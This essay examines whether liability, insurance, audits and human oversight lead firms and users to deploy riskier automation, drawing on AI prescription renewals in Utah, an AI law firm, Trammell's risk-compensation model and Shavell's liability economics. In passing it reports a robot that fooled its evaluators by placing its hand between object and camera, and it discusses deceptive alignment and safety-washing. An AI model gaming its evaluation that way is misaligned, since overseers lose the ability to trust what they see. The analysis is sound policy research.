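# Whether Liability, Insurance and Oversight Encourage Riskier Automation

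## How accountability could lead to more risk

Accountability mechanisms make someone answer for harm, pay for it, or check for it. For automated systems such as self-driving cars and medical chatbots, the main ones are liability, insurance, human oversight, audits and public safety commitments. They are meant to make automation safer, but they may also make it riskier, because a firm that feels covered may run systems it would otherwise have held back, and a user who feels protected may watch them less closely. A licensing effect is any increase in risky deployment or use that an accountability mechanism causes, regardless of how.

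In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI chatbot. Doctronic had doctors to check the AI's work and a malpractice policy that covers the AI. These safeguards protect patients, but they may also be part of the reason the programme exists. A doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the AI can act alone and the company samples 10% of later cases at random (Fortune, 2026). "We will take the risk," the co-founder Adam Oskowitz said in a report by IT Brief UK, predicting that the system would be far safer than a human doctor. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

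### What the mechanisms promise, and to whom

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It is meant to compensate victims, and it gives the public some assurance that firms have a reason to be careful. Under strict liability the responsible party pays even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than the required care. Either rule deters a firm less if it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it may cause, because it can lose no more than its assets. Legislators can also weaken the duty with a liability shield, which frees a firm from some liability, often on condition that it meets a safety requirement. For AI, the duty is often unclear. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says that courts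 have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility.

Insurers promise policyholders that a claim will not ruin them. Liability insurance also helps victims, because there will be money to collect. Human oversight is a promise to patients or clients that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. How well it works depends on that person's readiness to disagree with the machine, which is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Auditors give buyers and insurers an outside opinion on whether a system is sound. Developers who make public safety commitments tell governments and the public what precautions they will take, or what they will refuse to release.

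Regulators often ask for some combination of liability, insurance and oversight. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first AI-driven law firm, Garfield.Law, which helps small businesses recover unpaid debts. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance, as all SRA-regulated firms must. The founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all outputs for the moment, which would not be viable if the service became popular. On the podcast The Geek in Review (2025), he described plans to check a sample of outputs, and later to concentrate supervision on the riskiest cases, mainly those that a defendant contests. The SRA knew of this plan, and it is sensible if the early checks go well. Still, at both Garfield and Doctronic,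 human review is heaviest when the service is small and decreases as it grows.

### Four routes to more risk

**Risk compensation** means taking more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer. Usually the user or operator takes the extra risk, and may do so even when bearing the whole cost of a mistake, trading some of the added safety for speed or convenience. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a NASA paper by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, imagines a pedestrian who steps into traffic because every car will stop. It also discusses a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety operator, whose job was to take over when the automation failed, was looking at her phone. She had spent 36% of the drive watching a television show. Federal investigators faulted Uber for failing to deal with "automation complacency" among its operators.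 Morris and colleagues suggest that she shifted the safety risk to the car because it had so rarely needed her help. They call this a form of moral hazard, in a paper they describe as speculative. Risk compensation seems the better name, because on their account she had come to think the drive was less dangerous, and nobody had offered to pay for her mistakes. One test for risk compensation would be to tell users that the safeguard is off while keeping their insurance the same. If they become careful again, they had been compensating for the safeguard.

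**Moral hazard** means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. It can occur even when the danger itself has not changed, and it typically affects the deployer or developer that holds the policy. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, recounts that critics blamed marine insurance for reckless voyages and weak ships, and that an English court remarked in 1814 that it would be illegal to insure against the consequences of one's own wrongful acts. He adds that insurance may also change the behaviour of people other than the policyholder. Claimants may sue because an insurer stands behind the defendant, judges and legislators may widen liability because insurance will fund it, and underwriters may lower their standards for risks whose claims arrive years later.

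Parsons has a good explanation for why few people worry about moral hazard in motor insurance. A crash that injures a stranger is almost as likely to injure the careless driver. Factory accidents and defective products are different because one group creates the risk and another suffers it. The same is true when a company uses software to renew prescriptions, since its patients bear the physical danger.

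Insurers can respond to moral hazard by charging more for risky conduct, excluding recklessness from the cover, or setting a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. If their safety demands prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, the difference is the net regulatory effect of insurance. Deductibles also help detect moral hazard. If a firm takes more care when its deductible goes up, although the machine is exactly as dangerous as before, then the cover had been making the firm less careful.

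**Moral licensing** is behaving worse after a good deed or commitment, as if it had earned permission. The relevant people here are those who work for a developer or deployer. For example, an executive might sign a public safety pledge and later feel entitled to approve a hurried release. This could happen even if the pledge neither made the release safer nor shifted its costs to anyone else. The clearest sign of moral licensing would therefore be laxer safety decisions after an unrelated good deed, such as a charitable donation, even in private, where there is no one to impress.

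**Legitimation** means making a practice acceptable to others by attaching a safeguard to it, whether or not the safeguard works. It changes the views of the regulator, the customers or the public, while the firm may have wanted the practice all along. Utah's Doctronic programme may be an example. In March 2026, Perrone reports, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt to the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state declined to suspend the pilot and found the platform to be "operating safely at the standard of care."

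That was a fair answer for the first phase, when a doctor checks the AI's decisions before they affect the patient. It applies much less to the later phase, which the pilot is meant to reach. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, and much rarer errors can matter when the drug is a blood thinner. The state would be showing an interest in legitimation if it kept its approval despite evidence that the remaining checks catch little, whereas an official who withdrew permission on seeing such evidence would have been responding to safety.

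One product can open several routes to more risk. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, put them through 5,835 tests and earned a certificate under a standard called AIUC-1, which made insurance available. Fortune (2025) described the standard as a way to give businesses the kind of trust signals they expect in cloud security. ElevenLabs says that the certificate and the insurance help customers move from pilots to full deployment "with confidence." If they do, customers who expand because faults found in testing were fixed are compensating for a lower risk. If customers expand only once a policy will pay, that is moral hazard, and if they expand because the certificate reassures their boards regardless of what the tests found, that is legitimation. Sales figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to compare customers who had the testing without the insurance,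 or the insurance without the certificate.

### More use is not the same as more harm

Some sellers of insurance present wider adoption as a benefit of the product. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, said that its cover could encourage adoption by companies that had held back for fear that chatbots would fail, as GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, relates. Whether this is good or bad news depends on some simple accounting:

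**expected harm = amount of use × harm per use**

The amount of use is the activity level: how much, how widely and for what people use a system. Harm per use depends on the quality of the machine and on the care level, which is how much precaution people take each time. (Liability rules differ in which of the two levels they influence.)

Take a system with a million uses a year and 2 incidents per 100,000 uses, and add a safeguard that halves the rate.

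| Situation | Uses | Incidents per 100,000 uses | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Safeguard, same use | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguard, use up 50% | 1,500,000 | 1 | 15 |
| Safeguard, use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Safeguard, use up 150% | 2,500,000 | 1 | 25 |

If a safeguard removes a share *s* of the harm per use, total harm returns to its original level once use has grown by *s*/(1 − *s*). Use would have to double to cancel out the benefit of a safeguard that removes half the harm, but growth of about 11% would be enough for one that removes only a tenth. The main worry is therefore a weak safeguard that people find very reassuring.

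People can also become less careful as use grows. If the rate settles at 1.6 per 100,000 instead of 1, a million uses produce 16 incidents, still fewer than 20. If use also rises by 50%, there are 24. Mello warns that once people accept one use of AI in healthcare, they soon allow far more of it than they first envisioned. If the later uses are riskier than the early ones, the average rate rises even though nobody has become careless. Utah has so far moved in the opposite direction. Perrone reports that the programme dropped several medications, including one for irregular heartbeat, from its list of eligible drugs after safety concerns.

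These figures count only the machine's incidents, but people were already doing some of the work. Suppose people cause 3 incidents per 100,000 tasks. Then each task that moves from a person to the machine lowers total harm, even before the safeguard is added. The last row of the table has 1.5 million additional uses. If people had previously done all of those tasks, they would have caused 45 incidents, so the combined total falls from 65 to 25 even though the machine's own count rises. If nobody would otherwise have done those tasks, the total rises from 20 to 25. Total harm falls as long as more than about 11% of the additional uses replace human work.

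Real baselines are harder to measure. Leaving a task undone can also cause harm, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) defends the pilot partly on the ground that patients suffer avoidable harm when they miss their medication. But Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the licensing board, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months, so the visit that the chatbot replaces may also prevent some harm. As of July 2026 the state had released some initial data, but the only paper on Doctronic's technology came from the company's scientists. It found that the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations, and it did not test refills.

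"More adoption," "more risk per use" and "more total harm" are three different claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others. A safeguard could double a system's use, make each use safer, and reduce total harm.

There are three main views of how accountability affects risk. The first is that it invites risk, because people respond to the added safety by taking more risks, or use accountability as cover. The second is that it restrains risk, because firms that must pay for harm and satisfy an insurer take more care and choose not to deploy some systems. The third is that faster adoption is a proper aim of accountability, since delay also harms people. Much of the disagreement is factual: how much use grows and care declines once a safeguard is in place, whether the safeguard works as well as people believe, who bears the remaining harm, and how dangerous the old way of doing things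 was.

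## The case that safeguards and backstops invite more risk

People who think that safeguards invite risk often argue that danger is part of the price of driving fast or of releasing a powerful AI system. A safeguard lowers that price, and people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. David Henderson (2023), writing for Econlib, calls this an application of the law of demand. He recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter, who was about seven, asked to unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book from the back of the car. Her parents agreed, but because she would be less protected, Henderson slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely.

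The law of demand does not determine how much more risk people will take when a safeguard protects them. Henderson points out that the extra risk need not cancel the safeguard's whole benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that it had done so for a set of American car safety rules. If the extra risk cancels only part of the benefit, people are still safer than before. If it cancels all of the benefit, they are as likely to be harmed as before, and if it outweighs the benefit, they are more likely to be harmed.

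### A model with one developer

Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, uses a simple model to show that a safety measure can lead people to take so much extra risk that the total risk rises, even when everyone is rational and well informed. Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, according to Forethought's page *Philip Trammell*. He published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 12 May 2024. His main example is an AI developer whose system will either work safely or kill everyone, but the same algebra applies to anyone who deploys something that might go badly wrong.

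The model has three ingredients:

- *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the developer have done.
- *C* is how capable the system is, or how widely the developer deploys it. *C* = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe.
- *k* is how much better the developer considers life at *C* = 0 than the catastrophe.

The probability of survival is

**P = e^(−C/S)**

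where e is about 2.718. Survival becomes less likely as capability grows and more likely as safety work grows. The developer's payoff is 0 if the catastrophe happens and *C* + *k* if it does not, so its expected payoff is e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Trammell assumes that the safety researchers act first and the developer then responds, which allows the most risk compensation. If the developer had already fixed *C*, more safety work could only raise the chance of survival. Trammell also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, which excludes the separate problem of a developer cutting its safety budget because outsiders are doing the work.

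To find the developer's best choice, take the derivative of its expected payoff with respect to *C* and set it to zero:

e^(−C/S) − (1/S) × e^(−C/S) × (C + k) = 0

Dividing by e^(−C/S) leaves 1 = (C + k)/S, so

**C = S − k**

Putting this back into the survival formula gives

**P = e^(−(1 − k/S))**

If *S* is no larger than *k*, the developer stays at *C* = 0 and survival is certain. The table shows the results for *k* = 1.

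| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 |

Each increase in safety work makes survival less likely. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, the developer triples capability, and the chance of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.47. If the developer had not changed capability, the chance would have risen to 0.78.

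The developer adds capability until one more unit would raise its payoff by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of survival. The percentage reduction in survival is 1/*S* per unit, so doubling the safety work halves it. The percentage gain in payoff is 1/(*C* + *k*), so *C* + *k* must double to match. Since *k* is fixed, *C* must more than double. Capability therefore grows by a larger proportion than safety work, and because survival depends on the ratio between the two, the chance of survival falls.

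If *k* = 0, the developer thinks life without the risky system is as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expected to die soon unless the new technology produced a cure might feel this way. *C* then exactly doubles when *S* doubles, so the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises the chance of survival in this version of the model only if *k* is negative, meaning the developer would prefer the catastrophe to doing without the system.

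Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more, fewer or the same number of potatoes. A shopper who thinks the two are much alike will switch to carrots. In the model, carrots stand for capability and potatoes stand for survival. Safety work lets the developer have more capability at the same chance of survival, so it acts like better carrot farming, although its name suggests that it should increase survival.

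More-than-full compensation also occurs under a different formula, but it is much milder. In reply to a reader, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S, under which the first small steps in capability add almost no risk. With *k* = 0, the chance of survival again does not depend on safety work, but it stays at two-thirds. With *k* = 1, it falls from 0.89 at *S* = 1 to 0.75 at *S* = 16.

### Aeroplanes and the limits of compensation

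Trammell uses flying to show how safety improvements can first increase accidents and later reduce them. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Safety improvements made mass air travel possible, which led to more crashes. Once people were flying widely, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight. Airlines had little reason to offset these gains by taking more risks, because even the most reckless flying would only make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers the few minutes spent on the safety video.

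The basic model leaves out such a limit, because the developer can always gain by adding capability. In reality, extra capability eventually costs more than it is worth, even if it is perfectly safe. Suppose the developer never wants *C* to go above 3. With *k* = 1, this cap has no effect until *S* reaches 4, where the chance of survival is 0.47. After that, the developer has no use for more capability, so further safety work raises the chance of survival, to 0.74 at *S* = 10 and 0.90 at *S* = 30. Without the cap, it would have been 0.41 and 0.38.

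More-than-full compensation therefore needs two conditions. Life without the system must be better than the accident, and fear of accidents must be keeping use far below what people would otherwise choose. Most technologies meet the first condition, but the second varies a lot. Trammell uses drugs to illustrate the second. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off. Trammell thinks that if heroin were only as dangerous as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is today and eventually kill more people than it does now. NASCAR racing may also meet the second condition, because going a little faster can win a race, while ordinary drivers gain less from speed.

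The two conditions also suggest which safety work is least likely to backfire. Trammell recommends improving the safety of the medium-capability systems that developers were going to release anyway, while doing less for the more dangerous ones they are holding back. Another option is to combine safety work with a legal limit on *C*.

### Who gains from the extra risk

The developer in the model is choosing rationally, because its expected payoff rises from 1 at *S* = 1 to about 4.1 at *S* = 10, even though survival is less likely. When Peltzman first presented his findings at a workshop, Henderson similarly told him that if safer cars let people drive more intensely, that is a benefit because it saves time. A fall in survival alone therefore does not show that the safety work was a bad idea. If everyone shared the developer's gains and preferences, they would all accept the trade.

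The people who choose how much risk to take often have less to lose than everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. Suppose the public gains as much from capability as the developer does, but values the safe status quo at 10 units above the catastrophe, while the developer values it at only 1. With no cap on capability, the public's expected payoff falls from 10 at *S* = 1 to 6.1 at *S* = 4. It returns to 10 only when *S* reaches about 17.

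Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this kind of dip the "dangerous valley". They are writing about alignment, by which they mean how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. A system with very poor alignment is too risky for even a selfish developer to release, and one with very good alignment is mostly safe to release. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to find it worth releasing but still too dangerous for society. They favour getting across the valley over stopping work on alignment, and propose licensing rules that let a regulator block a release while the risk to the public is still too high.

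### Are developers holding back?

A reader of Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and that AI developers do not show much of it. If they are already going almost as fast as they can, safety work cannot lead them to go faster, so it is simply good. In the model, such a developer has already reached its cap. The reader accepted that developers might hold back in future and then relax as safety improved, but thought that much technical safety work would still help by giving everyone a similar picture of the risks. A developer who would otherwise have underestimated them would then not press ahead alone.

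Trammell largely agreed about AI at the time. He added a line to the post saying that it was not obvious to him whether compensation matters much for AI, but he guessed that it would matter more once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. He expected little compensation in 2024 because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. AI has become far more capable since then, so that reason is now weaker.

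Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while they can see unsolved safety problems, but will release one whose problems are hard to see or understand. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to find the hidden ones. On this view, the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, because that gives leaders a reason to wait.

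One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it. About a week after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. That is a striking case of a buyer that a visible fault did not put off, although a single contract cannot show how often developers delay a release. There are also commercial reasons to expect limited restraint. A company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. (Models with several competing developers come later, with the evidence on AI companies.)

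Restraint is easier to find in everyday uses of AI. Doctronic and Garfield.Law, for example, both started with a person checking every output. Both automate far less than they want to, so assurances about safety could change their behavior considerably. The objection about restraint is therefore much stronger for leading AI developers racing each other than for a medical or legal service waiting for permission to expand.

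Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could do harm even if nobody is holding back. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk four feet off the ground. The chalk will improve her grip, so she will fall from higher up. Likewise, if an AI disaster is certain eventually, and more powerful systems do more damage, then safety work that postpones the first disaster will make it worse.

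One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so that the disaster never happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires very precise control, which causing damage does not. These are good reasons not to expect perfect safety, but they don't show that disaster is certain, so a safeguard may still prevent it altogether. Another reply is that people could reduce the damage, as a net would for the climber. Postponing a disaster is worthwhile if they use the time to find ways to do this.

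The climber analogy better fits a growing service with a hidden fault. If doctors catch a chatbot's common errors but miss a rare one, their review may help the service spread to many more patients before anyone finds the rare error. The remedy is to keep the doctors and look for such errors while the service is small.

Trammell himself thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases. When researchers measure the effect of safety efforts, he says, they usually find some improvement. He suggests this is because the conditions for full compensation often fail, especially the second, and because people take time to respond.

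### Delays and mistaken beliefs about safety

The delay makes accidents less likely for a while, because the system is already safer and nobody is using it more aggressively yet. But it also makes compensation easy to miss, so a short study can show that a safeguard works at first without showing that the benefit will last. Trammell suggests that drivers may need years to notice that their cars are safer, perhaps by seeing fewer injured friends or watching a lot of advertisements, and speed limits take time to change too. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who sees no faster releases a month after publishing a paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect.

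People respond to how safe they think they are, which may differ from how safe they really are. In the model, a developer that always overestimates the amount of completed safety work by a factor of two chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. It takes more risk than a well-informed developer at every level of *S*, but when *k* = 1, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival for both. The effect of a single mistaken belief can be measured from *S* = 2, where a well-informed developer chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61.

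| What changes | True S | S the developer believes in | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Real improvement, which the developer knows about | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Real improvement, which the developer does not notice | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Empty assurance, which the developer believes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.22 |

Empty assurance is the worst of these because the developer takes all the extra risk and gets no extra safety. The false belief has no effect, though, on a developer already at its cap, because caution was not holding that developer back.

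Guest and colleagues call this the "false sense of security" problem. A system may look safe when it is not. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Techniques that work on today's AI may also create the impression that the risks are low in general, then fail on more capable systems. Developers may also do work mainly to look safe, which is called "safety-washing". To reduce the problem, Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. An audit helps only if it is a real test, since a weak one would also give false assurance.

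Some safety researchers have raised the same worry about their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents methods for reading and steering what happens inside an AI model, discusses how the research might backfire. One possibility is that people will become less concerned about deceptive alignment, where an AI only pretends to share its developer's goals, and that developers or countries will race harder as a result. The paper does not test this prediction.

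Researchers have tested a similar idea on medicine bottles. In 1972, American regulators began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Viscusi's *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with caps, apparently in part because parents were leaving the caps off. Poisonings from related products without caps went up, which Viscusi attributed to a "lulling effect" that made parents less careful with medicines in general. If that is right, a safeguard on one product can increase the danger from another.

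Later evidence on deaths is much more favourable to the caps. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, by staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that the packaging had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people were taking. The commission was judging rules in its own field, but *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, also reports large benefits, including a fall of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five. The review adds that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances in compliant packaging. That figure is weak evidence about whether parents have relaxed, because if most medicines come in such packaging, most of the medicines that poison children will too. Some parents probably did become less careful,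 but the evidence on deaths suggests that the caps saved far more lives than were lost through this carelessness.

### When the safeguard is an insurance policy

Insurance works differently from a bottle cap, because it reduces the loss to the policyholder without making the accident less likely or the victim's injury less severe. It would be useless in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so consider instead a firm whose accidents injure other people, and let *P* be the chance that no accident happens. Suppose a policy raises the firm's payoff after an accident from 0 to *i*. Its expected payoff is then

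P × (C + k) + (1 − P) × i = i + P × (C + k − i)

The first *i* on the right is the same whatever the firm does, so the firm behaves as if *k* had shrunk to *k* − *i* and chooses *C* = *S* − *k* + *i*. With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, an uninsured firm has a 0.61 chance of avoiding an accident. If insurance covers half the firm's loss, the chance falls to 0.47, and if it covers the whole loss, to 0.37. The victims gain only a better prospect of compensation. With the whole loss covered and no cap on *C*, further safety work does not help them, because the firm expands enough to cancel its effect.

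This is moral hazard, and its size depends on what the insurer charges. A fixed premium does not change the firm's choice of *C*, because the firm pays the same amount however much risk it takes. But if the insurer could see the risk perfectly and charge exactly the expected claim, (1 − *P*) × *i*, the premium would cancel the effect of the cover, and the firm would go back to *C* = *S* − *k*. Real premiums fall between these two cases. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the amount of moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay. Trout adds that insurers can reduce moral hazard through deductibles, risk-based premiums and monitoring their customers.

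A firm can have something like insurance without buying any if it is judgment-proof or expects a government bailout. Either has the same effect as a larger *i*, but no insurer charges for the risk or inspects the firm.

Human oversight can do several of these things at once. A doctor who catches errors makes the system safer, which raises *S*. But if the doctor also takes the blame for errors, the firm has less to lose, which raises *i*. Suppose again that *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, and that oversight raises *S* by a tenth but shifts half the firm's loss to the doctor. The chance of avoiding an accident then falls from 0.61 to 0.46.

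Oversight may also persuade a regulator to allow wider use, which raises the cap on *C*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that risk management can "launder acceptability through visions of control" even when control weakens. At *S* = 10, raising the cap from 3 to 6 would reduce the chance of avoiding an accident from 0.74 to 0.55, even if the firm's attitude to risk stayed the same.

Insurers can also set caps. If an insurer required the firm to double its safety work to *S* = 4 and keep *C* at 1 as a condition of coverage, the firm's chance of avoiding an accident would be 0.78, compared with 0.61 without insurance.

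## The case that liability and insurance restrain risk

A firm that never has to pay the strangers it injures can save money by being careless. Liability makes the firm bear its victims' losses, so it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to give up any use of a system that is worth less than the harm it causes. According to this deterrence argument, accountability will usually make firms more cautious.

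Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, gave the argument a mathematical form. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds up two costs for each use of something dangerous. If *x* is what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm an accident does, the cost to society is

**x + p(x) × h**

The best care level is the one that makes this sum smallest. Suppose an accident does 100 units of harm.

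| Care per use | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3% | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Under strict liability the firm pays for both its care and the harm it causes, so it spends 2 on care. Spending 1 more would prevent only 0.5 units of harm, so the firm stops at 2 and some accidents still happen despite the deterrent.

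Under negligence, suppose the courts require a firm to spend 2 on care for each use. If it spends 2, it owes nothing when an accident happens, so each use costs it 2. If it spends only 1, it must also pay for the expected harm of 5, for a total of 6. The firm therefore spends 2, and the two rules produce the same level of care, as long as the courts set the standard correctly and can tell whether the firm has met it.

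### When compliance becomes a licence

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much use they allow. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared them on this point, leaving aside legal costs and risk aversion. If the benefit of the *z*-th use is 10 − *z*, the first use is worth 9, the second 8, and so on. The firm continues until another use would cost it more than that use is worth.

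| Rule | Care per use | Cost to the firm per use | Uses | Expected harm | Benefits minus care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 | −35 |
| Negligence | 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Strict liability | 2 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Under strict liability, the firm stops after the fifth use, which is worth 5 to the firm and costs it 5. Under negligence, it continues to the eighth, because a careful firm does not pay for the harm its care does not prevent. The three extra uses are worth 9 to the firm, but they require 6 in spending on care and cause 9 in harm to other people.

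Once a firm has met the negligence standard, it can expand without paying for the harm this causes others. But negligence still leads to far less harm than no liability, so whether it encourages risk depends on what it replaces. A firm that had expected to pay for nothing becomes more careful and cuts back a little, while one that had expected to pay for all the harm it caused goes from 5 uses to 8. A liability shield for firms that meet a safety requirement has the same effect. Ordinary safety regulation can too because, as Shavell notes, regulators usually require precautions without limiting output. For example, a factory with smoke scrubbers still pollutes more when it produces more.

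Another gap in negligence is that courts can only enforce precautions they can check, and they can't check, in Shavell's example, how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Under negligence, a firm gains nothing in court from care that nobody can observe, whereas under strict liability any precaution that prevents accidents saves it money. Shavell (2024) counts this among the main advantages of strict liability. It matters for human oversight because a court can easily find out whether a doctor signed a prescription, but not how closely the doctor read it.

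Negligence also has advantages over strict liability. Strict liability gives potential victims less reason to stay out of danger, because they expect compensation. Negligence may be the better rule if how far pedestrians walk matters more than how far drivers drive. Strict liability also tends to produce more claims, although each negligence case costs more to decide. Legal costs are substantial under either rule. Estimates that Shavell cites suggest the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Finally, real courts make mistakes, so a careful firm may sometimes lose a case. This gives it some reason to exceed the standard and limit its activity, so the licence is less complete than the table shows.

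Customers can restrain a firm even without liability if they know the risks. Suppose the benefits in the example go to customers, who pay a price equal to the firm's costs. Under negligence, the price is 2. Customers who know about the remaining harm of 3 treat the full price as 5 and stop at five uses, but customers who think the harm is 1 continue to seven. Under strict liability, the price is 5, so customers stop at five uses whatever they believe about the harm.

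American courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They also generally require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell finds that no other country limits strict liability in this way, and that the requirement exempts many common activities however dangerous they are. If courts applied it to AI, a risky use could become exempt from strict liability once it was common.

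Strict liability also works badly when victims cannot tell who harmed them. If they can trace only a quarter of accidents to the firm, care costing 2 would reduce its expected payments only from 2 to 0.75. The firm would therefore take no care, continue to the eighth use, and cause expected harm of 64. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to make up for the cases that escape liability, here by multiplying them by four. Courts would need a good estimate of how many cases escape, which they may not have for software that gives bad advice to thousands of people in private.

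### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. A firm with $1 billion in assets might run a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss to other people. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm would go bankrupt after paying the first $1 billion, so it expects to pay only $10 million a year. It would run the system for a profit of $20 million a year, even though the system does more harm than good.

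The firm also takes too little care. Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of the accident, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, it would save the firm only $5 million. If the measure costs $30 million, the firm would not buy it, even though society would gain from it.

Negligence is better than strict liability at keeping a poor firm careful. If the courts require the measure, a firm that takes it owes nothing, so it saves the whole $10 million that it would otherwise expect to pay. It would therefore pay $8 million for the measure, which it would not do under strict liability. It would not pay $30 million under either rule. Strict liability is still better at limiting how much a firm does.

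Compulsory insurance can solve both problems if the insurer knows how risky the firm is. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, and the safety measure would reduce it to $50 million. The firm would now save $50 million by spending $30 million. It would also have to earn enough to cover the premium, so it would shut down a system that was not worth the risk. But the firm would not buy this much insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the cover is for losses it would never have to pay.

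If the insurer cannot see whether the firm has taken the measure, the premium is the same either way. A fully insured firm then saves nothing by being careful, and loses even the $5 million incentive it had before. The high premium may still stop the firm from running the system, but if the firm does run it, the system will be less safe. Shavell concludes that in such cases a ban on liability insurance could work better than a requirement to buy it. The Soviet Union had such a ban, and some American jurisdictions do not allow insurance against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for especially bad conduct.

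Trout cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental hazards, including one on drilling, and reports that compulsory insurance can help.

### Insurance as private regulation

Whether insurance makes firms safer therefore depends largely on what insurers can learn and what they do about it. In a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 law review paper, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can regulate risky conduct better than government, and sometimes do. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer profits from every loss the customer avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can also charge less than its rivals.

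Insurers can use several tools:

- **Premiums tied to risk.** A firm can compare the cost of a precaution with the discount it earns, and it buys the precaution if the discount is larger. Car insurers often gave discounts of 20% for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit that the buyer would otherwise have ignored.
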